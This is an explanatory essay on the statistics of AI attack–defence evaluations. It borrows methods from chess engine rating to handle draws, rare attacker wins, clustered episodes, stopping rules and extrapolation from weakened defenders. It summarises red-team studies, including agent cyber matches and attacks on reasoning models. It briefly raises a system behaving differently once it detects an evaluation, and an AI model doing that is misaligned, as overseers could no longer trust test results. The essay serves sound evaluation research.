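Normalized Elo is a poor measure of large gaps. Laskos's *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span* reports 105,000 games among six engines of very different strength. The strongest had a normalized Elo of 41.8 against the weakest, but the five steps between neighbouring engines added up to only 5.3. Ordinary Elo was much more consistent, with a direct lead of about 1,418 points and steps that added up to about 1,402, although for some other pairs the two figures differed by up to about 160. The direct lead depends on how draws are scored. The strongest engine won 6,996 games against the weakest, drew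 4 and lost none, so discarding the four draws would make the estimate infinite.

A single number may not describe players that draw at different rates. In *which engine is stronger?*, Schröder compared two engines that each score 55% against the same opponent. X1 wins 100 games, draws 900 and loses none, while X2 wins 200, draws 700 and loses 100. Counting each draw as half a point puts both 35 rating points ahead of the opponent. Schröder thought X1 was stronger because it never lost. H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, first agreed, then pointed out that X2 is much better at forcing or exploiting mistakes, and suggested rating "drawishness" separately from strength. AI attackers could differ in the same way. One that takes risks may both win and get caught more often than one that waits, so the tester needs to know whether winning or avoiding detection matters more.

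### Openings that favour one side

Engine testers also reduce draws by changing the starting position. According to Stockfish's FAQ, an evaluation of 0.0 now means a draw almost every time, while an advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of winning. Testers therefore choose openings that favour one side and play each opening twice, with the engines swapping sides. Stockfish's system records each pair of games as one of five outcomes, from two losses to two wins. This method accounts for the correlation between the two games and needs fewer games than scoring them separately.

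In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl tested the effect with the chess engines Stockfish 16 and Torch 1, which played 1,000 games per set of openings. With one balanced set, Stockfish won 64, drew 916 and lost 20. With an unbalanced set used in Stockfish's own tests, it won 375, drew 470 and lost 155. Its Elo lead, with draws counted as half a point, rose from 15 to 78. Its normalized Elo roughly doubled, so about a quarter as many games would give the same confidence.

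The engines didn't change. With draws dropped, Stockfish's lead was 202 points in the balanced games, a figure based on only 20 losses, and 153 in the unbalanced ones. Unbalanced openings make it easier to see which engine is better, but the larger lead they produce when draws count as half a point doesn't mean the gap has grown.

Undecided episodes also limit the lead that can be measured. In *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022), the Komodo developer Larry Kaufman explained that very strong engines may never lose from the favoured side. When two such engines play a pair of games and swap sides, the better one can at most win one game and draw the other, scoring 1.5 points out of 2. That 75% score corresponds to a lead of about 191 Elo points (Kaufman gave 192), and the measured lead can't exceed this however much stronger the better engine is. Pollock, in *Ptnml(0-2)*, quotes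 a test of two nearly equal Stockfish versions in which one side won both games in only 216 of 92,332 pairs.

Too much bias in the opening makes the pairs useless for comparing engines. In the thread *Drawkiller Openings Project*, Dann Corbit described an opening so bad that White loses by force. Each engine then wins once as Black, so the pair ends 1–1 even if one engine is far stronger. The inventor of normalized Elo, who posts as Michel, replied that the bias should be just large enough for one side to be fighting for a win and the other for a draw. Pohl likewise advises keeping the share of draws above 45%.

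Attack–defence tests with a large role advantage resemble Corbit's opening. Suppose the two models in the earlier hypothetical test swap roles. The role advantage in that test is 512 points and the capability gap is 408. The stronger model wins 99.5% of episodes as defender and about 35% as attacker, an average of 67%, which converts to a lead of only about 127 points. Testers who swap roles should estimate the role advantage separately instead of averaging over it.

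Evaluators could also make the contest closer by changing where it starts, such as by giving the attacker a foothold, but this might change the ranking, as Muller warned in the thread about draw death. He imagined player A, who plays perfectly except for blundering away a piece once in 10,000 moves, and player B, who never blunders but gives up a hundredth of a pawn on every move. From an even start, A loses 10 games in 1,000 and draws the rest. From positions on the edge between a draw and a win, A wins the match by 742.5 to 257.5. Laskos replied that real engines' errors don't follow such an extreme pattern, and Muller answered that nobody had enough data on rare errors to know. Similarly, if an AI defender loses five episodes in 1,000, those losses may mostly reflect how often it blunders, not how well it would hold out against an attacker already inside the network.

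### When the definition of a win decides the result

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It reports 23 attack–defence matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security exercises. In each 15-minute match, the teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each ran two agents at once, one defending its own machine and one attacking the opponent's. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Teams earned points for capturing flags and for keeping their services running.

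Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, usually because neither team captured a flag and both kept their services fully available. Only 3 of the 11 decisive matches were won by capturing flags. Attackers gained initial access to 13 of the 46 machines, but 7 of those footholds produced no flag, and only one attacker went on to gain full control. Some defenders broke their own services while patching, for example by changing remote-login settings that weren't vulnerable. One match ended in a draw after a team gained 100 points for a flag and lost 100 for downtime.

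The researchers compared the attackers' rate of initial access, 28.3%, with three definitions of a successful defence:

| Definition of defensive success | Machines | Rate | p-value against initial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| It also kept services fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| It also kept the attacker out throughout | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

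Defenders succeeded significantly more often than attackers under the loosest definition. Under the two stricter definitions, defenders succeeded less often than attackers, but neither difference was significant.

Patching and initial access can both happen on the same machine, so converting these rates into Elo points requires a rule for who wins each match. If the attacker wins by gaining access and the defender wins otherwise, the defenders won 33 to 13, a lead of about 162 points. If the attacker has to capture a flag, the defenders won 40 to 6, a lead of about 330. If the defender has to meet the strictest definition, the attackers won 13 to 7 with 26 undecided, and dropping those 26 puts the defenders about 108 points behind. All three figures are rough because there were only 46 machines, but the same matches can show a clear advantage for either role, depending on the rule.

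## How many episodes it takes to resolve rare attacker wins

Once testers have decided how to score an episode, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how often the attacker wins. The calculations below count undecided episodes as failed attacks. They also assume at first that episodes are independent, though in real tests they often aren't.

### No wins at all

If the attacker's win probability is p, the chance that it wins none of n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a winless record, set that chance to 5%:

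(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the attacker wins none of n episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its win probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 approximates −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 300 episodes without an attacker win, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the attacker's win probability is below about 1%, and therefore that the defender leads by more than about 800 Elo points.

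| Winless episodes | Upper limit on attacker win probability | Lower limit on the defender's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 392 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 799 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1,009 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1,600 |

Each tenfold increase in episodes raises the limit by about 400 points. Raising it from 800 to 1,200 takes 2,700 extra episodes, and the next 400 points take 27,000 more. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact thresholds as 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

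The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated tests. If the attacker's true win probability were 1%, about 5% of 300-episode tests would contain no attacker wins. The 95% is not the probability that the true value lies below the limit, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out when deriving the same formula for a text detector's false alarms.

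No number of episodes without an attacker win sets an upper limit on the defender's lead, because an attacker that could never win would produce the same record. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with harmful outputs, because the lower limit on their rate is zero when none appear in the sample. The rule of three also covers only complete episodes, and tests of separate stages without an attacker win need a different bound, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*.

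### From one win to twenty

When the attacker has won a few times, the standard tool is the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, which takes its limits directly from the binomial distribution. For k wins in n episodes, the 95% interval has these ends:

- The lower limit is the win probability at which k or more wins would occur 2.5% of the time.
- The upper limit is the win probability at which k or fewer wins would occur 2.5% of the time.

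In Elo points, the upper limit on the attacker's win probability becomes the lower limit on the defender's lead.

There is also an approximation simple enough to do in one's head. The standard error of a win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). By the slope formula given earlier, a small change in the win rate moves the lead by 174/(p(1 − p)) times that change. Multiplying the two gives:

standard error of the lead = 174 / √(n × p(1 − p)) ≈ 174 / √(attacker wins)

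The last step works because n × p is the expected number of wins and 1 − p is close to 1. With 10 wins, the standard error is about 55 points, so the 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 108 points, either way.

The table compares the two methods for hypothetical tests of 1,000 episodes.

| Attacker wins | Estimated lead | Exact 95% range | Range from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
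| 0 | infinite | above 973 | none |
| 1 | 1,200 | 901 to 1,839 | 859 to 1,540 |
| 2 | 1,079 | 856 to 1,446 | 838 to 1,320 |
| 5 | 920 | 772 to 1,115 | 767 to 1,072 |
| 10 | 798 | 692 to 926 | 691 to 906 |
| 20 | 676 | 600 to 762 | 600 to 752 |

(The limit for zero wins is 973 here and 1,009 above because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail.)

The approximation is good at 20 wins and tolerable at 10. With one win, it puts the upper end of the lead about 300 points too low. Applying a normal approximation to the win rate itself is worse, since one win in 1,000 gives a range from −0.10% to 0.30%, and a negative probability has no Elo equivalent. With zero wins, the estimated standard error is also zero, but as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, this doesn't show that the true probability is zero. *CORE-RL*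 (2026), a method for certifying trained control policies, uses the exact interval instead, and draws a new starting state for every episode so that the trials are independent.

Narrowing the 95% range for the capability gap to 50 points either way takes about 46 attacker wins. That requires roughly 9,300 episodes if the attacker wins 0.5% of the time and 46,000 if it wins 0.1%.

The capability gap is even less certain because it also includes the mirror match's error. In the earlier hypothetical example, with 5 attacker wins in the real match and 50 in the mirror match, the standard errors are about 78 and 25 points, which combine to √(78² + 25²), or about 82. The 408-point gap is uncertain by about 160 points either way, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only five attacker wins in the real match.

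Published counts are often smaller than this. Opus's 613-point lead over GPT-5.4 in Jain and colleagues' experiment is estimated from three attacker wins, and its exact range is about 420 to 890 points.

### Telling two attackers apart

Testers may care less about the exact lead than about whether a new attacker is better than the old one. A power calculation gives the number of episodes needed to detect a difference of a stated size. The usual settings are a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of that size four times out of five. For win probabilities p₁ and p₂, each attacker needs about this many episodes:

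n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

Suppose the first attacker wins 1% of episodes and the second is 100 points stronger, which raises its win probability to 1.76%. The variances sum to 0.0099 + 0.0173 = 0.0272, and the squared difference between the win probabilities is about 0.0000585. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 466, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,700 episodes per attacker.

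| First attacker's win probability | Second attacker, 100 points stronger | Episodes needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | about 190 |
| 10% | 16.5% | about 420 |
| 1% | 1.76% | about 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | about 36,000 |

In both of the last two rows, the tester ends up with about 36 wins for the weaker attacker and 64 for the stronger one. The extra episodes are needed only to produce that many wins. If the second attacker is instead 100 points weaker than the one that wins 1%, the requirement rises to about 6,400 episodes per attacker.

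Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs reaches similar numbers for harmful chatbot answers in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, about 121 points, takes 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 with a one-sided test, which only looks for an improvement. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would detect such a drop only 22.6% of the time.

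The same formula also gives the smallest difference that a given number of episodes will reliably detect. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, if the first attacker wins 0.5% of them, the second must win about 1.85% for the difference to be reliably detected, which would make it roughly 230 points stronger.

Running both attackers on the same environments and random seeds can reduce the number of episodes needed. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network layout. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), pairing runs this way multiplies the effective sample by about 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. The gain is usually small when wins are rare. If two attackers each win 5 of 1,000 episodes and they both win on only one seed, the correlation is about 0.2, so pairing helps about as much as running 25% more episodes.

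### When 1,000 episodes are worth far fewer

These figures assume that episodes are independent. In practice, testers build a few dozen environments and run each one many times, and episodes in the same environment tend to end the same way.

The standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

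design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per environment and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in results that lies between environments rather than between repeated episodes in the same one. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 50 environments with 20 episodes each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 1,000 episodes carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. Error ranges widen by a factor of √2.9, or about 70%.

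Recent measurements suggest that ρ is often much higher than 0.1 for AI agents:

- Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, had agents investigate simulated scientific systems three times each. The correlation between an agent's attempts on the same system was 0.45 for GPT 6 Astra, 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.66 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.
- In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 tasks had mixed results. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the variance expected from independent runs.
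- *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.655 for single-run scores, with a 95% interval from 0.389 to 0.846.

With 20 episodes per environment, correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 would make 1,000 episodes only about as informative as 70 to 105 independent ones. But these studies measured tasks that agents solve fairly often, and the correlation may be quite different for attacks that succeed once in hundreds of episodes.

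Ignoring the correlation between attempts at the same task makes results look much more precise than they are. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error of the average success rate was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5.

Whether the correction applies depends on the claim. If the tester only wants the attacker's win probability in one fixed environment, repeated episodes there are fine as long as they are otherwise independent. If the claim covers networks the attacker hasn't faced, more repeats can't replace more environments. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average score into two parts:

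variance = (between-task variance) / tasks + (within-task variance) / (tasks × repeats)

For a fixed total number of runs, using as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate, because it reduces the variance from differences between tasks without changing the variance from chance in individual runs. Ji and colleagues estimate that three attempts on each of 27 systems give 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of one attempt on each of 80, for almost the same number of runs. But building a new attack-defence environment costs much more than rerunning an old one, so the cheapest test will often use more repeats than this suggests.

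Reusing seeds causes the same problem less visibly. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) finds a design effect of 3.75 for runs that share seeds, and that sampling only three seeds makes the variation between them look close to zero when it isn't. Comparisons between paired runs were not affected. In an extreme case from outside agent testing, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used 50 seeds on each of 8 tasks, and the 400 runs were worth about 12 independent runs.

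Reruns of an agent are rarely identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, with ten passes over the same 500 tasks for each configuration. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the lowest and highest pass. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. Reruns therefore add information about how much chance affects the attacker's result in an environment, but none about other environments.

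Clustering is hardest to fix when episodes share a model. If every episode uses the same defender, the test can support a precise claim about that defender, but it counts as a single cluster for a claim about defenders in general. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) as the number of observations from one cluster that match n₀ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between observations in the cluster. This number grows without limit as n₀ρ approaches 1, so the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.01, the cap is the equivalent of 100 independent episodes, too few to show a win probability below 1%.

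For winless records, it is tempting to put the effective sample size straight into the rule of three. Kaur advises against this, because the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials. The better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each environment has its own win probability. Take 1,000 winless episodes, again with 20 in each of 50 environments and a ρ of 0.1:

| Method | Upper limit on attacker win probability | Lower limit on the defender's lead |
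|---|---|---|
| Treat all episodes as independent | 0.30% | 1,009 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.55% | 903 |
| Effective sample size in the exact formula | 0.87% | 824 |

The shortcut overcorrects here, but if ρ were much larger, it would be closer to the right answer than ignoring the clusters. The tester can't estimate ρ from a record with no attacker wins, so they have to assume a value or take it from another test.

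Testers also have to state what they are counting. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) records no false results in 20 physical components, or in 54 finer units drawn from them. The upper limit on the rate of false results is 13.9% when counting components and 5.4% when counting the finer units. Kaur describes a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, although the testers sampled five answers to each prompt. The card gives a rate per prompt, and readers cannot work out the rate per answer.

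What counts as one trial matters even more when the attacker learns between attempts. Kaur argues that a campaign of such attempts at the same goal is one trial, however many attempts it contains. In Jain and colleagues' multi-round contests, the smallest unit that could be independent is therefore the episode, not the round.

### Stopping rules

A tester who is paying for every episode may decide to stop as soon as the attacker wins. The ordinary estimate, wins divided by episodes, is then biased. If the true win probability is p, the average reported rate is:

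p / (1 − p) × ln(1/p)

If a tester stops at the first attacker win and divides one by the number of episodes played, the estimated win probability is too high on average. For a true probability of 0.5%, the average estimate is about 2.7%, because about one test in ten ends within the first 20 episodes and gives an estimate of at least 5%. If the tester instead decides beforehand to stop at the r-th win, where r is at least 2, and that win comes in episode N, then (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the win probability. For example, if the fifth win comes in episode 1,000, the estimate is 4/999, which gives the defender a lead of about 958 Elo points, compared with 920 if the tester used 5/1,000.

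Stopping when the record looks good is a bigger danger for safety claims. Suppose the attacker wins 1% of the time and the tester runs ten batches of 299 episodes. Each batch has a 5% chance of containing no attacker wins, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will contain none. Reporting only that batch would support a false safety claim.

Sequential tests let testers check results after every episode without inflating the error rate. The classic version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two stated win probabilities, for example 1% and 0.1%. It works like this with a 5% error rate on each side:

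1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each episode without an attacker win, multiply the ratio by 0.99/0.999. After each attacker win, multiply it by 10.
3. Stop and accept 1% if the ratio reaches 19. Stop and accept 0.1% if it falls to 1/19.

If the attacker never wins, this test accepts a win probability of 0.1% after 326 episodes. One win delays that to 581 episodes, while two wins within the first 185 lead the test to accept 1%. Accepting 0.1% only means that it fits the results much better than 1% does. Showing that the win probability is 0.1% or lower would take about 3,000 episodes without a win. A tester who wants an interval as well as a decision needs a confidence sequence, a set of intervals that stays valid whenever the test stops.

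Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require that the chance of ever certifying an unsafe system stay below the stated error rate, even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose what to test next and when to stop. For a one-step task, their lower bound reduces to the rule of three. Showing that the win probability is below 1% takes at least 298 winless episodes on average, whatever the stopping rule. They also warn that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration.

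### How much one win adds to a winless record

Kaur shows that one attacker win can be stronger or weaker evidence than a long run without any, depending on the rates being compared. Kaur measures the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under the other, and expresses it in bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

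Over 520 trials, a record with no failures and a record with one failure both favour a failure rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%. The record with no failures provides 3.779 bits of evidence for the lower rate and the record with one provides 2.772, so the first is about 1.4 times as strong. A 1% rate predicts about 5.2 failures and a 0.5% rate predicts 2.6, so even one failure is fewer than either rate predicts. Kaur writes in the abstract that the clean record outweighs a single failure, which could suggest that the two favour different rates.

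| Higher of the two rates | Evidence from no failures in 520 | Evidence from one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 bits for the lower rate | 2.772 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.882 bits for the lower rate | 0.879 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits for the lower rate | 0.625 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits for the lower rate | 0.963 bits for the higher rate |

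If the defender fails in about 0.133% of episodes, a run of 520 is equally likely to contain at least one failure or none. At lower rates, a run with no failures is more likely, so seeing a failure is more informative than seeing none. At higher rates, the reverse is true. This threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of episodes, so for 1,000 episodes it is about 0.07%.

Unlike a winless record, one win also shows that the attacker can beat this defender and puts an upper limit on the defender's lead, provided an audit confirms that the win is genuine. For one win in 1,000 independent episodes, that limit is 1,839 points.

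Kaur also calculates how much testers could gain from a procedure that better separates the two hypotheses. If an attack campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one, a single failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is safe. Testers would need about 4,400 failed trials to get the same evidence when the success rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign would succeed 85% of the time against the safe system too, one failure gives only about 0.6 bits. Testers can measure the success rate against unsafe systems by running the campaign on a system they know to be unsafe, but the result won't carry over if the system under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

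## Extrapolating from weakened defenders to the full-strength defender

If an attacker wins 0.3% of episodes, a tester who runs 1,000 episodes will see about three attacker wins. The same attacker might win hundreds of episodes against a weakened version of the defender. If its win rate falls in a regular way as the defender gets stronger, testers can use a few hundred episodes against several weakened versions to estimate the rate at full strength. The estimate depends on the pattern continuing beyond the defender strengths they tested.

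### The procedure, with a worked example

1. Choose one way to weaken the defender, and keep the attacker, the environment and the rules the same.
2. Pick several levels at which the attacker wins between a few percent and about half of episodes, and place the full-strength defender on the same scale.
3. Run episodes at each level and convert each win rate to log-odds.
4. Fit a straight line of log-odds against level.
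5. Extend the line to full strength, and compute an interval for the prediction.
6. Run the full-strength defender directly and compare the result with the prediction.

Suppose the full-strength defender uses 64 units of computation per episode, and testers build weakened versions that use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. Full strength is then three doublings beyond the strongest weakened version. The attacker plays 100 episodes against each weakened version, and undecided episodes count as failed attacks.

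| Defender's computation | Attacker wins in 100 | Log-odds | Wins on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −0.41 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 22 | −1.27 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 10 | −2.20 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 4 | −3.18 | 4.2 |
| 64 | not yet run | | 0.29 |

A least-squares line through the four log-odds has a slope of about −0.92 per doubling and predicts an attacker win probability of 0.27% at full strength. It weights the four points equally, although the last one rests on only four wins. The fitted values in the table come from logistic regression, the standard way to fit log-odds to counts of wins and losses, which gives more weight to more informative levels. Its slope is −0.91, or about 158 Elo points per doubling, and it predicts a full-strength attacker win probability of 0.29%, which means the defender leads by about 1,015 Elo points.

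The predicted log-odds are −5.84 with a standard error of 0.75, so the 95% range runs from −7.31 to −4.37. That corresponds to an attacker win probability between 0.07% and 1.2%, or a lead between about 760 and 1,270 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the slope, because any error in it grows with each doubling in the extrapolation.

Suppose the testers then run 300 episodes against the full-strength defender and the attacker wins none. If the predicted win probability of 0.29% is exactly right, this would happen 42% of the time, so the result is consistent with the line. But it is evidence against the top of the range, because an attacker with a 1.2% win probability would win none only about 2% of the time. Adding the 300 episodes to the fit lowers the estimate to about 0.20%, with a range from 0.06% to 0.74%.

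Three hundred direct episodes can show that the line is too optimistic about the defender, but not that it is too pessimistic. If the line is right, six or more attacker wins would have about a 2% chance, allowing for the uncertainty in the fit. Showing that the line is too pessimistic would take about 4,500 episodes without an attacker win, because the bottom of the predicted range would remain plausible until then.

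The savings are smaller than they first appear, since the 400 episodes against weakened defenders give only about the same precision as 620 direct ones. If full strength lay six doublings beyond the strongest weakened level instead of three, the predicted win probability would be about 0.02%, and the same 400 episodes would give about the same precision as 3,800 direct ones. The method therefore saves the most episodes when it extrapolates furthest, which is also when a slight curve in the trend causes the most error.

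Testers can improve the precision by moving episodes to the strongest of the weakened levels. With 332 episodes there and 68 at the weakest level, the standard error falls from 0.75 to about 0.60. But with only two levels, testers can't check whether the relationship is linear, because a line fits any two points perfectly.

### Ways to weaken a defender

The ideal handicap makes the defender worse at the same contest. Many handicaps also change what the attacker has to do to win.

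| Handicap | Natural scale | What may change besides strength |
|---|---|---|
| Less computation | Doublings | The defender may skip whole checks when its budget is very small |
| Random errors | Error rate | The worst decisions get worse, while the best stay as good |
| Smaller model | None, though a capability score can stand in | Gaps in knowledge may open particular attack routes |
| Fewer tools or permissions | None | Attacks that a missing tool would have exposed become invisible |
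| Head start for the attacker | Minutes, or steps already completed | The contest begins from a different position |

Reducing computation is usually the best way to weaken a defender, because the model, tools and task stay the same and doublings give evenly spaced levels. But it may not weaken a strong defender enough. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the chess engine Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions and still about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 home computer. A defender that thinks for longer about each log entry may also act too late on a live network, so testers should check that extra computation helps before they extrapolate from the weakened defenders' results.

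Chess sites often weaken engines by adding errors. Lichess offers eight computer levels, from under 400 Elo to over 2,800. On every level except level 8, the engine searches for several good moves, adds a random amount to the score of each, and plays the move with the best adjusted score. Levels 1 to 5 all search to the same depth and differ only in the size of these errors. From level 6 up, the search also gets deeper. A line fitted to levels 1 to 5 would therefore measure the effect of fewer errors but would not measure the effect of deeper search.

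*Playing Strength* reports the chess programmer Tord Romstad's argument that a player's practical strength depends mainly on the quality of its worst moves. A defender weakened by occasionally ignoring an alarm at random may lose in quite different ways from one that examines every alarm too briefly. Random errors may be a reasonable model of the full-strength defender's rare losses if those losses come from blunders, but if they come from attacks too subtle for it to recognise, random errors will produce many attacker wins that don't resemble them.

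Smaller models bring the same problem in a less predictable form. A small model may never have learned how a certain login system works, so the attacker wins every time by exploiting it, while a larger model may block that attack completely. Parameter counts don't provide evenly spaced levels either. Testers can use general capability scores instead, as Engels and colleagues did, but then they have to account for the plateaus in the relationship between those scores and defender performance.

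Removing tools changes the contest most abruptly. Without access to network logs, even an excellent defender can't see some attacks, and restoring the logs adds a new ability rather than more of the same skill. Results from such a defender can show which tool stops which attack, but they are a poor basis for a trend line extrapolated to the full-strength defender.

Giving the attacker a head start leaves the defender unchanged, and the real contest is simply the case where the head start is zero. Go players have long used this method. The weaker player begins with extra stones on the board, and the difference in rank between two amateurs is roughly the number of stones needed for an even game. But a player who faces nine extra stones has to complicate the position and hope for mistakes, which is a different task from playing well on an empty board.

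Openings that favour one side do something similar in chess. In the forum thread *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* (Matovic, 2024), Dann Corbit invents a ten-game match in which the stronger engine wins four games and draws six from equal openings. He suggests that if biased openings hand the weaker engine two wins, the stronger engine's score might become five wins, two losses and three draws. With half points for draws, its lead falls from 147 to 108 Elo points, and the two losses don't show how the weaker engine could win from an equal start. Similarly, episodes in which an AI attacker starts with a stolen password show how it exploits the password, but not whether it could have obtained one.

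### How steady the slope is in chess

Testers have often measured the strength of chess engines at different search budgets. They usually count the budget in nodes, the positions an engine examines before each move.

Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, expected each doubling of the node budget to add slightly less strength than the one before. Instead, he found data in which Stockfish gained only 40 Elo points from 100 to 200 nodes, but 286 from each of the two doublings from 3,125 to 12,500. Kai Laskos objected that the first figure is unreliable because Stockfish doesn't follow very small node limits exactly. Laskos repeated the test with Critter, which does, and played 4,000 games for each doubling, giving an error of about 10 points.

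Critter's gains from 100 to 51,200 nodes were 108, 111, 188, 404, 356, 302, 272, 231 and 201 points. The gain per doubling nearly quadruples and then falls by half. Extending a line from any three consecutive doublings to the next three can therefore go badly wrong in either direction:

| Doublings measured | Predicted gain over the next three | Measured gain over the next three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 800 nodes | 407 | 1,062 |
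| 800 to 6,400 nodes | 1,062 | 704 |

If a defender's strength followed the first pattern, a tester would underestimate its odds of winning at full strength by a factor of more than 40. If it followed the second, the tester would overestimate them by a factor of about eight, so an attacker that looked harmless on the extrapolated line could be a serious problem.

The gain from each doubling keeps shrinking at larger node budgets. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes more than 110,000 games with two leading engines, in which the gain shrank until the curve was almost flat. Blass quotes a match between 102.4 million and 51.2 million nodes. The side with more nodes won 11 games, lost 3 and drew 86, a gain of only 28 Elo points.

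Some of this flattening comes from how chess counts draws. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports tests with the engine Gaviota in which the gain per doubling fell much less once he left out draws. The same is true of the matches Blass quotes. Without draws, the gain is about 329 points at 6,250 nodes and about 226 instead of 28 at 102.4 million nodes, although the 226 figure depends on just three losses. Testers should therefore apply the same rule for undecided episodes at every level, and check whether the slope stays similar under a different rule.

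The starting position can also hide the effect of a handicap. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess played two copies of Stockfish against each other from openings that favour one side, giving one copy 200,000 nodes and the other 100,000. The copy with the larger budget won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462, a lead of about 105 Elo points if draws count as half a win, or 213 if they are excluded. PavelChess concludes that about a quarter of the openings were so one-sided that even twice the search budget couldn't save the weaker position. Attack–defence environments can have the same fault. If an attack succeeds or fails in a given network whatever the defender does, episodes there flatten the slope without measuring the defender's strength.

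Extrapolating from numbered strength levels is unreliable unless someone has measured the distance between them. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) rated their chess-playing language models in 1,000 games against each of eleven Stockfish levels. The levels run from 1320 to 2788 Elo, in steps of between 86 and 281 points. A tester who saw only levels 3 to 5 and assumed equal steps would put level 10 at about 3,355, some 570 points too high. The measured ratings give a much better prediction. They imply that the best Llama model, rated 2630, should score about 29% against level 10, and Junkin and Nathanson report winning results in 30% of those games. The model still beats level 10 fairly often, so this agreement doesn't test predictions for rare wins.

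### More thinking time for AI defenders

Language models that reason before they answer have a similar setting, since developers can let them think for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks succeeded against two early OpenAI reasoning models as the models spent more computation on each answer. In many of the tests, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero, although the researchers hadn't trained the models against those attacks.

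On some tasks, though, attack success rose at first as reasoning increased, possibly because a model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. A tester who ran only the lowest reasoning levels would get a slope with the wrong sign. Where the rules were ambiguous, attackers sometimes found requests that didn't clearly break them, and more reasoning didn't reduce the success of these requests. A straight line fitted to such results would continue towards zero after the actual rate had levelled off.

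The slope also depends on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that extra reasoning made smaller open models more robust too, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could read it, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust. An attack–defence test should therefore give the attacker the same view of the defender at every level, and that view should match what a real attacker would see.

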